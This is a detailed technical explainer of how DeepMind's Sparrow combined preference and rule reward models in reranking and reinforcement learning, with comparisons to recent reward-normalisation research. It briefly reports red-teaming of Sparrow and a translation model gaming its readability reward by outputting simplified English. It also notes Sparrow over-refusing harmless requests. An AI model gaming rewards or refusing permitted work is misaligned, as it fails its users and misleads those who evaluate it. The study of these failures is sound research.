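During reinforcement learning, Sparrow played several roles, and the role determined which version scored its output:

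| What Sparrow was writing | Preference model used |
|---|---|
| A reply to the user | Both |
| A search query | The one trained on all the data |
| A turn in the user's role | The one trained without evidence |

A search query is the first step towards a reply with evidence, so scoring it requires a preference model trained on such replies. Turns in the user's role never include evidence.

Reranking used only the preference model trained on all the data. Sparrow had to choose between candidate replies that quoted a web page and candidates that did not, and only that model had learned from comparisons between the two. The other version's score would be a poor measure of whether a quotation made a reply better.

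### Why preferences and rules can conflict

Many of the people who chose between replies had never done either of the rule tasks. Glaese and colleagues suggest that these raters "may unknowingly pick rule-breaking responses", and give this as one reason training did not reduce violations of some rules. The GopherCite comparisons came from a different project, whose raters judged plausibility, support and overall preference.

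Suppose a user describes a rash and asks what to put on it. One reply recommends a cream and quotes a health website. The other gives some general information and suggests asking a doctor, as Sparrow's rule on medical advice requires. If 70% of raters prefer the first reply, the Preference RM should learn to score it about 0.85 higher than the second. The extra evidence task doesn't help here, because the recommendation is plausible and the website supports it.

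The Preference RM is meant to predict what raters choose, so a higher score for the rule-breaking reply would be correct here. More comparisons from the same raters would only reinforce that score. DeepMind could have taught every preference rater the rules, but the raters would then have had to keep all 23 in mind while comparing four replies.

Following rules can also make an agent less helpful, as Anthropic found with its evasive agents. An agent that answers every question with "I can't answer that" would be nearly useless, but it would score well on most of Sparrow's rules because only four of the 23 concern ordinary helpfulness. When DeepMind trained an agent on preference scores alone, raters liked its replies far more than DPC's, but it broke the rules more often.

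## Combining the scores to choose among eight replies

DeepMind added Sparrow's preference and rule-violation scores during training but multiplied them in conversation. The method of combining them affected how Sparrow behaved when raters liked a reply that broke a rule. In conversation, Sparrow wrote several replies to each message and showed the user the one with the highest combined score. Glaese and colleagues call this reranking, or reranking@8 when Sparrow writes eight replies.

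### Eight candidates

Sparrow wrote four replies without searching. It then wrote two search queries, Google returned two results for each, and Sparrow wrote one reply from each result, for a total of eight replies. The replies differed because Sparrow drew each token at random from the most likely options that together held 80% of the probability. The reward models scored all eight replies, and the user saw the highest-scoring one, along with its evidence if it had any.

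Reranking also determined whether Sparrow showed evidence. Without reranking, that choice was made in advance by comparing the probabilities of a search query and a direct reply as the next turn. With reranking, it could be made after Sparrow had generated replies with and without evidence. Glaese and colleagues looked at turns where raters had wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none. In some, every search result was poor, and reranking had picked a reply that didn't use them. In others, such as medical questions, a normal answer with evidence would have broken a rule, and Sparrow had correctly declined to give one.

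Reranking takes a lot of compute at every turn, because with 23 rules, eight replies need 184 rule scores as well as eight preference scores. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute during training but adds none when the model replies. DeepMind used both reranking and reinforcement learning, and raters liked the replies more with reranking regardless of how DeepMind had trained the underlying model.

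Reranking can only choose from the replies Sparrow has already written, so if all eight break a rule, the user still gets one of them. Unlike LaMDA's filter, Sparrow's formula has no safety cut-off, so a violation only lowers a reply's score.

### The formula

The combined score is:

score = [exp(r) ÷ (exp(r) + exp(a))] × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

Here r is the reply's Preference RM score, a is the average Preference RM score on the validation set (data held back from training), and p_1 to p_n are the rule scores. Glaese and colleagues do not state n, but it is presumably 23, the number of rules in the full list.

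The part in square brackets depends only on the centred preference score, d = r − a. It simplifies to the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d)). It equals 0.27 when d is −1, 0.50 when d is 0, 0.73 when d is 1 and 0.95 when d is 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that a rater would choose the reply over one with an average score.

The logistic function levels off at both ends, but because the formula multiplies the scores, a one-point difference in preference score matters much more at the low end. Going from −4 to −3 multiplies the preference factor by 2.6, while going from 3 to 4 multiplies it by only 1.03, even though a one-point lead always predicts the same vote between two replies. Preference therefore has a large influence on the choice when all eight replies are poor, and the rule scores have more influence when all eight are excellent.

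The rest of the formula is the geometric mean of the n rule scores, which is the n-th root of their product. If every rule score is 0.9, the geometric mean is also 0.9, whereas the product of 23 such scores is about 0.09. *Ego2Act* (2026), which grades generated videos on task completion and physical plausibility, gives this property as one reason for choosing a geometric mean over a product.

The Rule RM evaluates the whole dialogue, so if Sparrow claimed to have a body three turns ago, all eight candidates will probably score badly on that rule. A factor that all eight share doesn't affect their order, but the rule's scores may then do little to distinguish candidates that repeat the claim from those that don't.

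### Products of experts

Glaese and colleagues describe the formula as "loosely inspired" by the product of experts, a method from Hinton's *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002). Hinton combined several probability models of the same data by multiplying their probabilities and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Each model, or expert, can constrain one aspect of the data and leave most others open. In a model of English sentences, one expert might check that the tenses agree and another that the verb agrees with its subject. A sentence has to satisfy both to get a high probability.

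The usual alternative is a mixture, which averages the experts. *Training capsules as a routing-weighted product of expert neurons* (2019) compares a mixture to a logical OR, because a high probability from one expert can be enough to accept a case, and a product to a logical AND, because a low enough probability from any expert can rule a case out.

In Sparrow, the preference factor and the 23 rule scores take the place of the experts. The formula does not need the rescaling, because dividing all eight scores by the same number would not change which is highest. A larger difference is that Hinton preferred to train the experts together, so that their product fitted the data, while DeepMind trained the Preference RM and the Rule RM separately. Hinton notes that the probabilities from separately trained experts need to be raised to a fractional power before they are multiplied. The n-th root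 does this to Sparrow's rule scores, but the formula applies no fractional power to the preference factor.

### What one rule is worth

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and shows the weights:

log(score) = log(preference factor) + (1/n) × (log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_n)

Preference has a weight of 1 and each of the 23 rules has a weight of 1/23, so the rules together weigh as much as preference. Hinton remarks that giving an expert a weight of 100 is equivalent to having 100 copies of it. By the same reasoning, Sparrow's formula ranks replies as if it multiplied the 23 unweighted rule scores by 23 copies of the preference factor.

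Taking the root never changes which of two products is larger, so it makes no difference when two replies have the same preference score. It can change the choice only when one reply has the higher preference score and the other follows the rules more closely.

The scores in this example are invented. Reply A gives medical advice, and raters tend to like it. Reply B is average and breaks no rule.

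| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Centred preference score | +1.0 | 0 |
| Preference factor | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| Score on "no medical advice" | 0.01 | 1 |
| Score on each of the other 22 rules | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of the rule scores | 0.819 | 1 |
| Combined score | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Combined score without the root | 0.007 | 0.50 |

The Rule RM is 99% sure that A breaks a rule, and Sparrow shows A anyway. Without the root, B would win easily.

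With the root in place, B would win only if A's rule score were below about 0.00016, which means the Rule RM would have to assign a probability above 99.98% to a violation. A well-calibrated classifier should rarely assign a probability that high, given how often raters disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule. The training penalty also discourages such extreme probabilities.

### When the violation wins

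A beats B whenever A's preference factor, multiplied by 0.819, is larger than B's. An average reply has a factor of 0.5, so to beat one, A needs a factor above 0.5 ÷ 0.819, or 0.611. The logistic function reaches 0.611 at a centred preference score of about 0.45. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that 61% of raters would choose A over B at that score, so a fairly small majority is enough to outweigh A's near-certain violation.

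B is safe if raters like it enough. The preference factor can never exceed 1, so A's combined score can never exceed 0.819, however popular A is. B's own preference factor passes 0.819 at a centred preference score of about 1.5, and above that point no reply with A's rule scores can beat it. In between, A needs a larger lead the better B is:

| Clean reply's centred preference | Score the violating reply must exceed | Share of raters who would then prefer the violating reply |
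|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.77 | 56% |
| −1 | −0.71 | 57% |
| 0 | 0.45 | 61% |
| 1 | 2.12 | 75% |
| Above about 1.5 | No score is enough | – |

The rules therefore affect the choice most when there is a good alternative reply. In the earlier rash example, the reply that recommended a cream led by about 0.85 points. If that reply has the same rule scores as A, it wins unless the other reply's centred preference score is above roughly 0.8.

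It is hard to know how often a clean reply scored that highly. The average a comes from comparisons that include replies by DPC and by earlier versions of Sparrow. A better-trained agent should usually score above that average, which would move its replies towards the range where rule scores matter more. The example shows that the formula can pick a reply that almost certainly breaks a rule, but not how often it did.

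### Overlapping rules and longer lists

Some bad replies break several rules at once. A hateful remark about someone's background could violate the rules on identity attacks, insults, harassment and general harm, and each low score reduces the geometric mean further. Suppose a reply scores 0.01 on every rule it breaks and 1 on the rest, and its rival is an average reply that breaks none:

| Rules broken | Geometric mean | Centred preference needed to win |
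|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 0.45 | No score is enough |

The penalty for an offence thus depends partly on how many rules describe it. DeepMind wrote five rules about hate and harassment but only one about legal advice, so the formula will tend to penalize bad legal advice less than an insult, even if nobody intended that. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects more broadly to grading systems that score each criterion separately and then add up the results, because they treat the criteria as an unordered checklist and ignore how one depends on another.

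The result for A and B doesn't depend much on assuming n is 23. DeepMind's evaluation under adversarial probing covered only 18 of the rules, and with n = 18, A would still win by 0.57 to 0.50. B wins only if n is 12 or less.

Longer lists of rules make the problem worse. With 500 rules, a single score of 0.01 would reduce the geometric mean to just 0.99. Reply A could then beat an average clean reply with a preference lead of only about 0.02, which corresponds to barely more than half of raters favoring it. Each added rule would therefore weaken every existing rule unless DeepMind changed the formula.

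### Is there a good reason for the root?

There is a reasonable case for taking the 23rd root, because rule scores are estimates and small doubts about 23 rules compound when the scores are multiplied. Suppose an evasive reply scores 0.99 on every rule and a fuller answer scores 0.95. The products are 0.79 and 0.31. If the evasive reply has an average preference score, its combined score without the root is 0.40, and the fuller answer cannot reach that even with a perfect preference factor. With the root, the rule factors are 0.99 and 0.95, and the fuller answer can win with a preference-score lead of less than 0.1. Removing the root could easily have produced an agent that avoided saying much.

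One drawback of taking the root is that mild doubt across many rules can score the same as one severe violation. A reply that scores 0.82 on all 23 rules has the same geometric mean as reply A, with its one score of 0.01. A plain product also gives both replies the same score, but it penalises them heavily.

Developers often choose a geometric mean because it penalizes low scores more than ordinary averaging does. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the default way to combine scores on separate criteria is still to add or average them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted sum lets a response miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks sets of items, uses a weighted geometric mean to make its reward sensitive to a low score on any objective, and sets a small minimum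 for each score so that one very low score cannot reduce the reward to zero.

That sensitivity depends on how many scores there are. *Ego2Act* combines two, so a 0.01 and a 1 give a geometric mean of 0.1. Sparrow combines 23, so one 0.01 gives 0.82 if the other scores are all 1. How low a score can go also matters. *Grounding the Score* (2026) picks the best of eight solutions to visual reasoning problems by the geometric mean of the scores for their steps, and a step that fails completely gets a score close to zero. In Sparrow, a rule score of one in a million would reduce the geometric mean to 0.55, so a single violation can still lower it substantially if the classifier is extremely sure of the violation. *Grounding the Score* found that the geometric mean was the best or nearly the best of the several methods it tested, though most of the others gave similar gains.

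*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids the trade-off for the most serious criteria by setting a response's reward to zero if it scores below 0.5 on any criterion marked essential. If the medical advice rule were marked essential, A would get zero reward, and small doubts about the other rules would not add up.

### How far the formula is from a logical AND

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derived a formula very close to Sparrow's from an explicit goal. They treated each reply as either good or not, and wanted the model to produce the same replies as before but favour the good ones. To do this, they multiplied each reply's original probability by the probability that it is good.

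Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training with this penalty multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor found by dividing the reply's reward by the penalty's strength and taking the exponential of the result. If the strength is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reply is good, this factor equals that probability. At any other strength, the same reward makes goodness count for more or less.

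A classifier that scores one reply at a time, such as the Rule RM, outputs that probability directly. Preference models need a further step because their scores are meaningful only relative to other replies' scores. Wang and colleagues call a reply good if a rater would prefer it to some reference reply. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that preference is the logistic function applied to the reply's score minus the reference's score. Sparrow's preference factor is the same expression, with the validation average as the reference score.

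To make a model good in several ways at once, Wang and colleagues add the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The product is the probability that the reply is good on every count, if the judgements are independent once the prompt and reply are fixed. In one of their examples, one reply has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Adding the raw preference scores gives both replies the same total, but multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.45, which favours the balanced reply by a factor of 1.8.

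Their method would give Sparrow's formula without the root. Reply A's score would then be 0.007, the estimated probability that A both beats an average reply and follows all 23 rules. Sparrow's actual formula gives A a score of 0.60, which is not an estimate of that probability.

The independence assumption is doubtful because Sparrow's rules overlap, but this doesn't justify using the root for A. The chance of following every rule can't be higher than the chance of following any one of them, so for A it is at most 0.01, however closely the rules are related, yet the root gives 0.82. The root would be correct for a reply that scored 0.9 on every rule and always followed either all of them or none, since its chance of following them all would be 0.9, not 0.09. DeepMind's own test of whether a dialogue had broken any rule kept within the upper limit because it used the highest violation probability,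 which is one minus the lowest rule score.

So the root moves Sparrow's formula far from a logical AND when one rule is clearly broken, which is when an AND would be most useful. Wang and colleagues advise against weighting the sum of logarithms, since they see no clear motivation or interpretation for the weights, and adjust the balance through the reference instead. With a lower reference for helpfulness, replies reach the flat part of the logistic curve sooner, and further gains in helpfulness count for less. This would also work in Sparrow's formula with the root still in place. Lowering the reference by one point raises A's centred score to 2 and B's to 1, and B then wins with a combined score of 0.73 to A's 0.72.

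They tested the method on reranking as well as reinforcement learning. They trained separate reward models on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, sampled up to 191 replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. A reply counted as a success if a larger reward model, which played no part in the choice, rated it above the original model's median on both properties. Adding the transformed scores produced more successes than any weighted sum of the raw scores that they tried. This is good evidence that multiplying probabilities works better than adding raw scores. The experiment doesn't test the root in Sparrow's formula, because there were only two properties and none of the alternatives was a geometric mean.

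Wang and colleagues also tried using the same reference score for all prompts, much as Sparrow used a single average for every conversation, and got worse results than with no transformation. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the gaps between scores, so a score of 1 might be excellent for one question and poor for another. DeepMind's centring term should have limited this variation, but any that remained could still change which reply was chosen. If the Preference RM scored every reply to one question a point too high, B would beat A on that question and lose to it on others, even though raters' preference between the two was the same throughout.

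## Combining the scores into a training reward

DeepMind also used the two kinds of score to train Sparrow by reinforcement learning, but here it added them instead of multiplying them. Glaese and colleagues give this reward for a reply to the user:

reward = W(preference) + (1/n) × [W(p_1) + … + W(p_n)] − β × T − γ × (1 if the reply is malformed, otherwise 0)

W stands for whitening, which subtracts a score's running mean and divides the result by its running standard deviation, a measure of how widely the score varies. p_1 to p_n are the rule scores. T is the number of tokens in the reply and β is much smaller than 1, so each extra token lowers the reward slightly, which encourages short answers. γ is much larger than 1, so a reply in the wrong format gets a much lower reward. The paper gives no values for β or γ. It also doesn't explain how the two preference models used in training share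 the single preference term.

Whitening is necessary because the two kinds of score have very different scales. A preference score has no upper or lower limit, while a rule score must lie between 0 and 1. In the reranking example, reply A gives medical advice that raters tend to like, while reply B is average and breaks no rule. A's preference score is 1 higher, but its near-certain violation lowers the average of its 23 rule scores by 0.99 ÷ 23, or about 0.043. If DeepMind had added the raw numbers, a preference lead of 0.043 would have offset a violation, and a reply has that lead if 51% of raters prefer it.

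Subtracting the mean shifts the scores of A and B by the same amount, so only the division affects which of them earns more.

The search queries and user turns that Sparrow wrote during training received only a preference score. The rules describe how Sparrow should behave, and a simulated user who followed them all might never have provoked it into breaking one. The reward for a search query did not depend on the answer that Sparrow then wrote. Glaese and colleagues call this "myopic" and note that the answer's reward could in principle also count toward the query.

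### How the reward changed Sparrow

Each training episode covered a single statement. The system took an unfinished conversation, added the prompt for whichever role Sparrow was playing, and had Sparrow write the next turn token by token. Sparrow received a reward only when the turn was complete.

DeepMind trained Sparrow with advantage actor-critic, or A2C. The actor is the language model that writes the reply. The critic is a small network on top of it that predicts, at every token, the reward the finished reply will receive. The algorithm subtracts this prediction from the actual reward to get the advantage. If the critic predicted 0.2 and the reply received 0.7, the advantage is 0.5, and the algorithm makes the tokens in that reply more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely. Subtracting the prediction matters because a reward of 0.7 might be excellent in a hostile conversation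 and poor in an easy one. The researchers also tried V-MPO, an algorithm that needs more compute, and found no significant improvement.

An agent trained this way can end up giving the same high-scoring reply to everything. To prevent this, DeepMind penalised Sparrow for moving away from its starting model, a version of Chinchilla fine-tuned on replies that raters preferred and on dialogues in which it broke no rules. The penalty was 0.2 times the KL divergence, which measures how far Sparrow's output probabilities had moved from the starting model's.

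Even with a weight of 0.2, a modest difference in reward can change the agent's behaviour a lot. In the ideal case that Wang and colleagues analysed, training would multiply the odds of one reply over another by about 148 if its reward were one unit higher. Real training presumably stops well short of this.

Because the models shared Chinchilla's frozen layers, DeepMind could run five of them at once during training: the agent with its critic, the starting model, two preference models and the Rule RM.

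### Where the conversations came from

An agent learns to follow a rule only if training puts it in situations where it might break the rule. In training, Sparrow continued unfinished conversations, which DeepMind drew from four sources. One was a filtered set of ordinary requests for information from ELI5, a dataset taken from Reddit. Another was a set of conversations between people and earlier agents, some friendly and some adversarial, which the researchers cut off at random points.

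DeepMind used a language model to supply more hostile questions because red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults, is expensive to do with people. It gave Chinchilla the opening of a numbered list, such as a list of medical questions to ask an AI, and let it fill in the questions. Each prompt used an adjective picked at random from a list that included "medical", "legal" and "sexual", and requested questions to ask either "an AI" or "someone".

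The remaining source was Sparrow itself. If a new turn was in the right format and earned more than a minimum reward, the system added it to the conversation and put the longer conversation back in the pool, up to 12 statements. Sparrow could then continue it as either the user or the agent. Anthropic's reinforcement learning had used only single replies to conversations that people had already held, so its agent never had to continue a conversation that its own earlier replies had shaped.

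### Two readings of the whitening

The formula whitens each rule score separately and then averages the results. In the main text, however, Glaese and colleagues describe the rule reward as the mean of all the rule scores, and say they normalised the outputs of the preference and rule models independently before adding them. This could mean that they averaged the 23 raw scores first and then whitened the average.

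Whether reply A or reply B earns the higher reward can depend on whether DeepMind whitened the rule scores before or after averaging them. Suppose the preference score has a standard deviation of 1, so A keeps its lead of 1 after whitening. If DeepMind whitened each rule separately, the violation lowers A's reward by 0.99 ÷ 23, divided by the standard deviation of the medical advice score. If DeepMind whitened the average, the divisor is instead the standard deviation of that average. Either way, B earns the higher reward only if the standard deviation used is below about 0.043.

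An average of 23 scores usually varies much less than any one of them, so it is much more likely to fall below that limit. For a rough estimate, suppose the Rule RM always outputs exactly 0 or 1. *DARO* (2025), a paper on weighting training problems by difficulty, derives the standard deviation of such a score as √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the share of 1s. The last column below also assumes that Sparrow breaks all 23 rules equally often and independently of one another.

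| How often Sparrow breaks the rule | Standard deviation of its score | Cost to A if each rule is whitened separately | Cost to A if the average is whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.43 | 2.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 1.36 | 6.53 |

B gets the higher reward when the penalty is above 1. With separate whitening, that happens only if Sparrow gives medical advice in fewer than about one reply in 540. With a whitened average, it happens if Sparrow breaks each rule in fewer than about 4.5% of replies. If Sparrow broke each rule in 1% of replies, training would favour the medical advice with separate whitening and strongly discourage it with a whitened average.

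Most real rule scores are less extreme than 0 and 1, which lowers the standard deviations and raises the penalties. Overlap between rules lowers the penalties in the last column, because scores that rise and fall together make the average vary more. The true penalties could therefore be quite different, but the gap between the two readings is probably large.

The formula is more exact than the prose, and it supports whitening the scores separately. But the prose, both in the main text and in the appendix that contains the formula, better fits whitening their average. The paper doesn't make clear which method was used, which makes Sparrow harder to reproduce.

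Under either reading, the reward differs from the reranking formula in how it treats very popular replies. In reranking, A cannot outrank a clean reply that raters like enough, because the preference factor levels off. The training reward has no such ceiling. If a violation lowers the reward by 0.43, a preference lead of more than 0.43 outweighs it, however good the clean reply is. Reinforcement learning could therefore push Sparrow towards replies that reranking would later reject.

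### Rare violations and noisy scores

With separate whitening, a violation lowers the reward more when the rule is rarely broken. In the ratings used to train the Rule RM, the violation rate was 41% for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions and 9% for the rule against threats. If Sparrow had broken the rules at those rates in training, a threat would have lowered the reward about 1.7 times as much as a claim to have feelings.

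The extra weight depends on how rarely a rule is violated, not on how harmful the violation is. The rule on legal advice had the lowest violation rate, at 8%, so bad legal advice would have lowered the reward slightly more than a threat. If DeepMind whitened the average instead, a violation of any rule would lower the reward by the same amount.

Separate whitening also changes the balance during training. As Sparrow learns to follow a rule, the standard deviation of that rule's score falls, so each remaining violation carries a larger penalty. The table shows this penalty more than tripling as violations fall from 1% of replies to 0.1%. This is useful to a developer who wants to eliminate the last few threats.

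However, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies errors as well as violations. Suppose Sparrow almost never makes threats, and the Rule RM's scores for the rule against threats average about 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A harmless reply that happens to score 0.96 is two standard deviations below average, so it loses 2 ÷ 23, or about 0.09. A near-certain violation of a rule that Sparrow breaks 41% of the time receives about the same penalty.

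Several studies have found this problem when developers normalise rewards across replies to the same prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in each update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound. Sparrow's running statistics covered many different conversations, which should have made very small standard deviations less common, though a rule that Sparrow hardly ever broke could still have produced one.

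The rules also had little influence as a group. Each whitened score has a standard deviation of 1, but the average of 23 uncorrelated rule scores has a standard deviation of only 1 ÷ √23, or about 0.21. The preference score isn't averaged, so its standard deviation stays at 1. If the preference and rule scores were also unrelated to each other, preference would account for about 96% of the variance in their sum.

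Sparrow's rule scores were surely somewhat correlated, since several rules overlap and one network produced all the scores from the same dialogue. An average correlation of 0.2 between rule scores would raise the standard deviation of their average to 0.48, still about half that of the preference score. Whitening the average itself would raise its standard deviation to 1, the same as that of the preference score.

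### How researchers normalise several rewards now

Combining rewards with different scales is still a problem, and recent work mostly studies it in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO has no critic. The agent writes several replies to each prompt, and the algorithm normalises each reply's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. When there are several rewards, developers have usually added them and then normalised the total.

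The reward that varies most can then dominate training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained models to translate English into Japanese using one score for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. One model learned to maximise the readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually returned simplified English instead of Japanese. Normalising each reward before adding them prevented this. With the Llama model, an automated judge preferred the resulting translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary GRPO. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar failure with two rewards for reasoning. Adding the rewards before normalising gave one roughly ten times as much influence on the updates as the other.

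Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that adding rewards before normalising them also discards information. Suppose an agent writes two replies and two tests each award 0 or 1. If one reply fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the other reply passes both tests, the advantages are the same, even though it did better. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the sum across the whole training batch. Before the batch step, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. Sparrow did not lose information in this way, because its running statistics carried over from one prompt to the next.

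Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on software tool use, mathematics and programming. For tool use, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method. Compared with GRPO, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains are modest, but the five runs make them more believable.

The closest parallel to Sparrow comes from image generation. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a Bradley-Terry preference score with a checklist of yes-or-no questions about whether the image matches the request. Training on either reward alone made the other score worse. Normalising the two rewards separately and training on both improved both scores, and the images matched their requests better than with the checklist reward alone. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*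 (2026) also normalises preference and rubric scores separately, but takes the means and standard deviations from the whole batch, which is closer to what DeepMind did.

Normalising rewards separately puts them on the same scale, but developers still have to choose their weights. Ichihara and colleagues show that if K uncorrelated rewards are normalised and added with equal weight, each has a correlation of 1 ÷ √K with the total. If Sparrow's preference score and 23 rule scores were uncorrelated, adding them with equal weight would have given preference a correlation of only 0.20 with the reward. Dividing the rule scores by 23 raises that to 0.98. Dividing them by √23, or about 4.8, would have given the rules as a group the same spread as preference.

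*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's log of training runs, reports that its first GDPO run normalised five rewards separately and failed because the main reward, for correct answers, was diluted. Three later variants also failed to beat the existing method, but one crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so they weren't clean tests. The log recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct.

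Choosing a weight may not be enough to balance two rewards if one is much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and within 4,000 tokens, and it quickly learned to write short answers at the expense of correct ones. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Most of Sparrow's rules are also easy to satisfy, so increasing their weight might have made little difference up to some point and then made the agent evasive.

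Researchers also disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that division can make rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 look as far apart as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. In its experiment, subtracting the mean without dividing led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. But when Liu and colleagues removed the division from GRPO, the model never learned the required format, and none of its outputs followed it.

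*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) adds the rewards using chosen weights, then divides the sum by a number based only on the correlations between the rewards. This makes updates smaller when the rewards tend to rise and fall together, without changing the balance between them. Hu and colleagues compared their own method with GDPO and GRPO by training programming models of four sizes with seven rewards. Their method had the highest average pass rate at every size. For the largest model it reached 51.5%, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. At the three smaller sizes, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so normalising each reward separately doesn't always help.

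### When an earlier violation hides a new one

Normalisation cannot recover information that the rule scores lack. The Rule RM scored whole dialogues, but each training episode rewarded a single statement, so an earlier violation could have hidden a new one. This is an inference from the design, and DeepMind did not report measuring the effect.

Suppose Sparrow claims to have feelings in a conversation with no earlier violations, and the rule score drops from 0.98 to 0.05. The reward for that reply falls sharply. If Sparrow repeats the claim two turns later, the score might only fall from about 0.05 to 0.03. The second claim is just as much a violation, but the drop is more than 40 times smaller, so training would do very little to discourage it.

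A reply that follows the rule would also get a low score in that conversation because of what Sparrow said earlier. The critic should correct most of this, because it takes the same conversation as input and can learn to predict the low score. The advantage of a reply that follows the rule then stays close to zero. But the critic can't restore the missing difference in score between a reply that repeats the claim and one that doesn't.

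Such conversations were probably common enough to matter. In some of the human dialogues, people were trying to make an agent break a rule, and a random cut could easily fall after they had succeeded. The minimum reward kept the worst of Sparrow's own replies out of the pool, but a reply with a high preference score could break a rule and still meet the minimum. Earlier violations would also have made a rule's score vary more across the training data, so whitening would have reduced the penalty for new violations even in conversations with no earlier ones.

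Researchers who train agents for long conversations have a related problem. *MICA* (2026), on emotional support, notes that a single reward for a whole dialogue gives little information about individual turns. *EIBench* (2026) uses a simulated user whose emotional state changes after each reply, and bases the reply's reward on that change. DeepMind could have done something similar by subtracting the rule score before a reply from the score after it. A reply that broke no rule would then have received almost no penalty for an old violation, even without a critic. But the repeated claim to have feelings would still have lowered the reward by only 0.02, because the Rule RM already scored the rule as broken. To penalise the repeated claim properly, DeepMind would have needed a Rule RM that scored only the latest reply, with the rest of the conversation as context, but its raters had judged whole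 dialogues.

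## What the combined reward did to helpfulness and rule-breaking

DeepMind got its best results by training Sparrow with reinforcement learning and then running it with reranking@8. Raters chose this version's replies more often than any other version's, and people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in only 8% of conversations. According to DeepMind, the original prompted model, DPC, broke rules roughly three times as often. Training also had side effects that neither measure could detect. Sparrow refused some harmless requests, and it became more likely to guess about people when it should have said it didn't know.

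### How DeepMind measured both

To measure helpfulness, DeepMind asked raters to choose among three replies, one from the model under test and two from versions of DPC. One version of DPC searched before every reply and the other never did. If raters had seen only two replies, often only one would have included evidence, and raters might have formed a habit of always picking the same kind. A model exactly as good as both baselines would win about a third of the time.

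Each dialogue began with one of 200 user messages. Half were questions from ELI5, and the rest came from conversations in which DeepMind had told people to ask Sparrow factual questions. Sparrow was trained on other ELI5 questions, which may have given it a small advantage over DPC. The test covers factual questions well but provides little evidence about other requests, such as writing or personal advice.

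DeepMind measured rule-breaking by asking participants to try to make a model break one of 18 rules and then judge whether they had succeeded. It left out the general harm rule and the four helpfulness rules, so an agent that refused every request would have done almost perfectly on this measure.

Participants had just tried to make Sparrow break a rule, so they were not neutral judges of whether it had. DeepMind used independent raters to compare specific and general rules, but its main evaluation relied on the participants' own judgments. The 8% is also a rate per conversation. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once.

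### Better on both measures

Glaese and colleagues plot how often raters preferred each model against how often they got it to break a rule. They describe the result as a Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. Sparrow with reranking@8 came first on both, so strictly speaking it is the only model on the frontier. The chart shows that DeepMind's methods improved on the baselines, but it doesn't show how much helpfulness DeepMind would have had to give up to get the violation rate well below 8%.

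Accounts of the baseline's violation rate differ a little. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives it as 20%, which is 2.5 times Sparrow's 8%. Three times Sparrow's rate would be 24%. DeepMind tested more than one version of DPC, which may explain the difference. Violations fell by at least 60% on either figure.

The preference rates appear only in the paper's charts. The error bars are 68% credible intervals, and 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, so small gaps between models may not be real.

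People can prefer a reply that is wrong, so some of the researchers also fact-checked 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the version of DPC that never searched. They rated 63% of Sparrow's answers true, compared with 44% of DPC's. Around 80% of Sparrow's answers were true or mostly true. The people who had held the conversations found Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy 69% of the time, and DPC 54%. These results are encouraging, but the researchers were grading their own system. Sparrow could also search the web while this version of DPC could not, so the improvement can't all be due to the combined reward.

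### What reranking and training each contributed

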